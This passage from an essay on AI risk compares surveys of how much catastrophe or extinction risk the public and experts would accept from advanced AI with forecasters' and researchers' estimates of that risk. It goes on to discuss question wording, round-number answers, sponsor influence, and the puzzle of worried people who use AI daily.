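Few surveys have asked AI specialists to put a number on the risk they would accept. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for a 2025 report on the future of AI research. Seventy-seven per cent put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of directly pursuing artificial general intelligence, while 23% preferred the direct pursuit. About 70% opposed halting research on general intelligence until researchers could fully control it.

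The two answers are compatible, since most of these researchers want the work to continue and want it to be acceptably safe. But the survey did not define "acceptable". The 77% could include researchers who would accept a 5% risk of extinction to cure most diseases as well as researchers who would accept no more than one in a million.

An informal poll on an online forum asked for the highest probability of catastrophe from advanced AI that people would accept, and the median answer was 1%. The respondents were all forum readers interested in AI risk, and there were so few of them that one or two different answers could have moved the median a long way.

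Its agreement with the Australian result is therefore weak evidence. SARA seems to be the only large public survey from 2023 to 2026 that asked people whether they would tolerate a stated probability of AI catastrophe. But it gave them probabilities to accept or refuse and did not ask for the highest one they would accept.

### The stated limits beside the estimates

If about half of the public would refuse a 1% risk, it matters whether the actual risk is above or below 1%. Researchers have asked specialists how large the risk is much more often, though with different definitions of disaster.

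| Who was asked | What counts as the disaster | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.1% |
| AI experts, same tournament | The same | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, same tournament | The same | 3% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
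| Audience at a Harvard event | Nearly the same as the researchers' question | Mean 50.5% |

The last two rows come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which compares the audience's answers with an earlier survey of AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about the danger, so its figure is useful mainly as a warning that results can depend on who answers.

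A limit of 1% would rule out AI on five of the six rows. The exception is the superforecasters' estimated risk of extinction, which is well below the limit, but their estimate for a catastrophe is more than twice the limit. So anyone applying the finding that Australians would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe would need to know whether they meant the death of everyone or of a tenth of humanity.

Whether the risk counts as acceptable can also depend on the standard used. On the superforecasters' figures, the average person's risk of being killed by AI is about 1 in 13,500 a year, just inside HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for someone living near a plant. On the AI experts' figures, it is about 1 in 1,900, roughly five times that limit. HSE's limit for large accidents is far stricter.

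The tournament's forecasts also date from 2022, before most participants had used a chatbot, and both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. A newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), used the Delphi method with 272 experts, who gave their judgements separately, saw how the others answered and could then revise their own.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* presents experts' probabilities of catastrophic harm for 2025 to 2030, assuming that developers and governments take pragmatic steps to reduce it. These figures aren't directly comparable with a forecast for 2100. A 1% risk over five years would add up to 14% over 75 years if each five-year period carried the same risk, which is higher than the superforecasters' 2.1%. The assumption about precautions also matters, because the public's limit presumably applies to the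 risk that remains after them.

Average estimates of AI risk hide most of the disagreement among experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who considers it effectively zero. Its survey found that the experts who knew least about AI safety worried least. Learning the arguments could make people more worried, or worried people could be more likely to read them. The public's limit on acceptable risk would forbid AI if Yampolskiy is right and would not restrict it if LeCun is right.

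### How much weight the answers can bear

Fischhoff and his co-authors warned that small changes in wording can change people's answers about unfamiliar matters. In January 2026, for example, pollsters for the Minderoo Foundation's *Data Privacy Data Centres and Copyright* (2026) asked 2,010 Australian adults how the country should regulate AI. Given a choice of strict rules, a balanced approach or minimal rules, 36% chose strict rules "that limit risk, even if it slows innovation" and 53% chose balance. Given only two options, 69% supported strict regulation.

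About a third of Australians want strict rules for AI, and another third would choose them if they had to pick a side. Many other polls offer only two options. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), for example, reports that 59% of Americans wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. A middle option would probably have drawn people from both groups.

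One remedy is to explain the subject to respondents before asking their views. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), a group at the University of Maryland, gives them a briefing that presents the concerns about AI and then the views of experts who disagree. The briefing makes answers better informed, but it can also sway them. The 2025 version introduces some of the concerns as "long term or hypothetical", which might lead respondents to dismiss them before reading what they are.

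*Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) questions how much AI researchers and governments should rely on surveys. Its pilot questionnaire asks people to describe in their own words how AI could benefit them and put them at risk, what system they would create if they had a magic wand, and how that system might harm somebody. The answers show what people care about, but a regulator could not derive a probability from them.

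Survey answers about small probabilities have a different problem. People who play extinction games for pence respond too little to the size of the stakes, and survey respondents win or lose nothing by their answers. Many people may read "1%" as "very small". If the question gave the risk as 80 million expected deaths instead, more people might well reject it.

The numbers in these surveys are also suspiciously round. SARA asked about 0.5%, 1% and 5%, the forum's median was 1%, and the AI researchers' median was 5%. People who type in a probability tend to choose 1, 5, 10 or 50, so the median can jump between these numbers even when beliefs barely change. And a survey that asks about nothing below 1% can't distinguish people who would accept 1 in 200 from those who would accept only 1 in a billion. Kent's limit for colliders and Jones's cut-off for AI differ by much more than that, and the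 public might agree with either.

A survey could measure how much risk of catastrophe people would accept from advanced AI by starting at one in a billion and raising the risk until each person refused. Half the sample could start at the highest risk and work down, to see whether the starting point changes the answer, and everyone could answer again a month later. I expect many people's limits would move by a factor of ten or more, but it would be useful to know whether that factor is ten or a million.

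Survey sponsors usually have a view on the subject. Noetel used SARA's results to argue for an Australian AI law, mandatory safety tests and independent audits. About nine in ten of SARA's respondents said such safeguards would increase their trust. Minderoo is a foundation with policy aims, and the Future of Life Institute had called for a pause in AI development years before its poll. The Delphi study also has a corporate sponsor, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which reviewed the design but, according to the paper, had no influence on the results.

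Sponsors probably affect the choice of questions more than the answers. Noetel's team compared AI with aviation, which is one of the safest things people do. If they had asked whether AI should be at least as safe as driving, they would presumably have found similar support, but a much smaller gap between how safe AI is and how safe people want it to be. But organisations with no obvious stake in the answer find similar levels of concern. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in September that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival from AI and that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

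Concern has also been growing. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), a text-message survey of 3,543 Australians in October 2025, found that 25% saw a risk of human extinction from AI within 20 years, up from 20% in 2023. Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026) reported Lowy Institute survey results showing that the share of Australians who think AI's risks outweigh its benefits rose from 52% in 2024 to 65% in late 2026. A limit on acceptable risk taken from a 2025 survey may already be out of date, unless people's tolerance has stayed the same while they have come to see more danger.

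### Worried people who use AI every day

In Fox News's December 2025 poll, 48% of American voters used AI at least monthly, up six points since June, and 63% were extremely or very worried about it. At least 11% were therefore in both groups. Rutgers found in August 2026 that 48% of daily users were worried, compared with 50% of all Americans. Apparently, using AI doesn't reassure people much, and some use it despite being worried.

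Starr would have taken this as a sign that people accept the risk. SARA asked Australians what stopped people using AI, and 57% named privacy and 32% distrust of the companies. These reasons mostly concern the user's own data and dealings. On Starr's reasoning, the danger of catastrophe seems to have little effect on whether people use AI.

But the inference works badly here, because giving up AI does almost nothing to protect the person who gives it up. Suppose AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone, a billion people use it, and the risk is proportional to the number of users. A woman who stops using it lowers the risk to herself by 1 in 50 billion and loses a tool that may help her at work every day. She would be foolish to stop for her own safety, but she could still vote for a law that made everyone stop, since that would remove the whole 2%.
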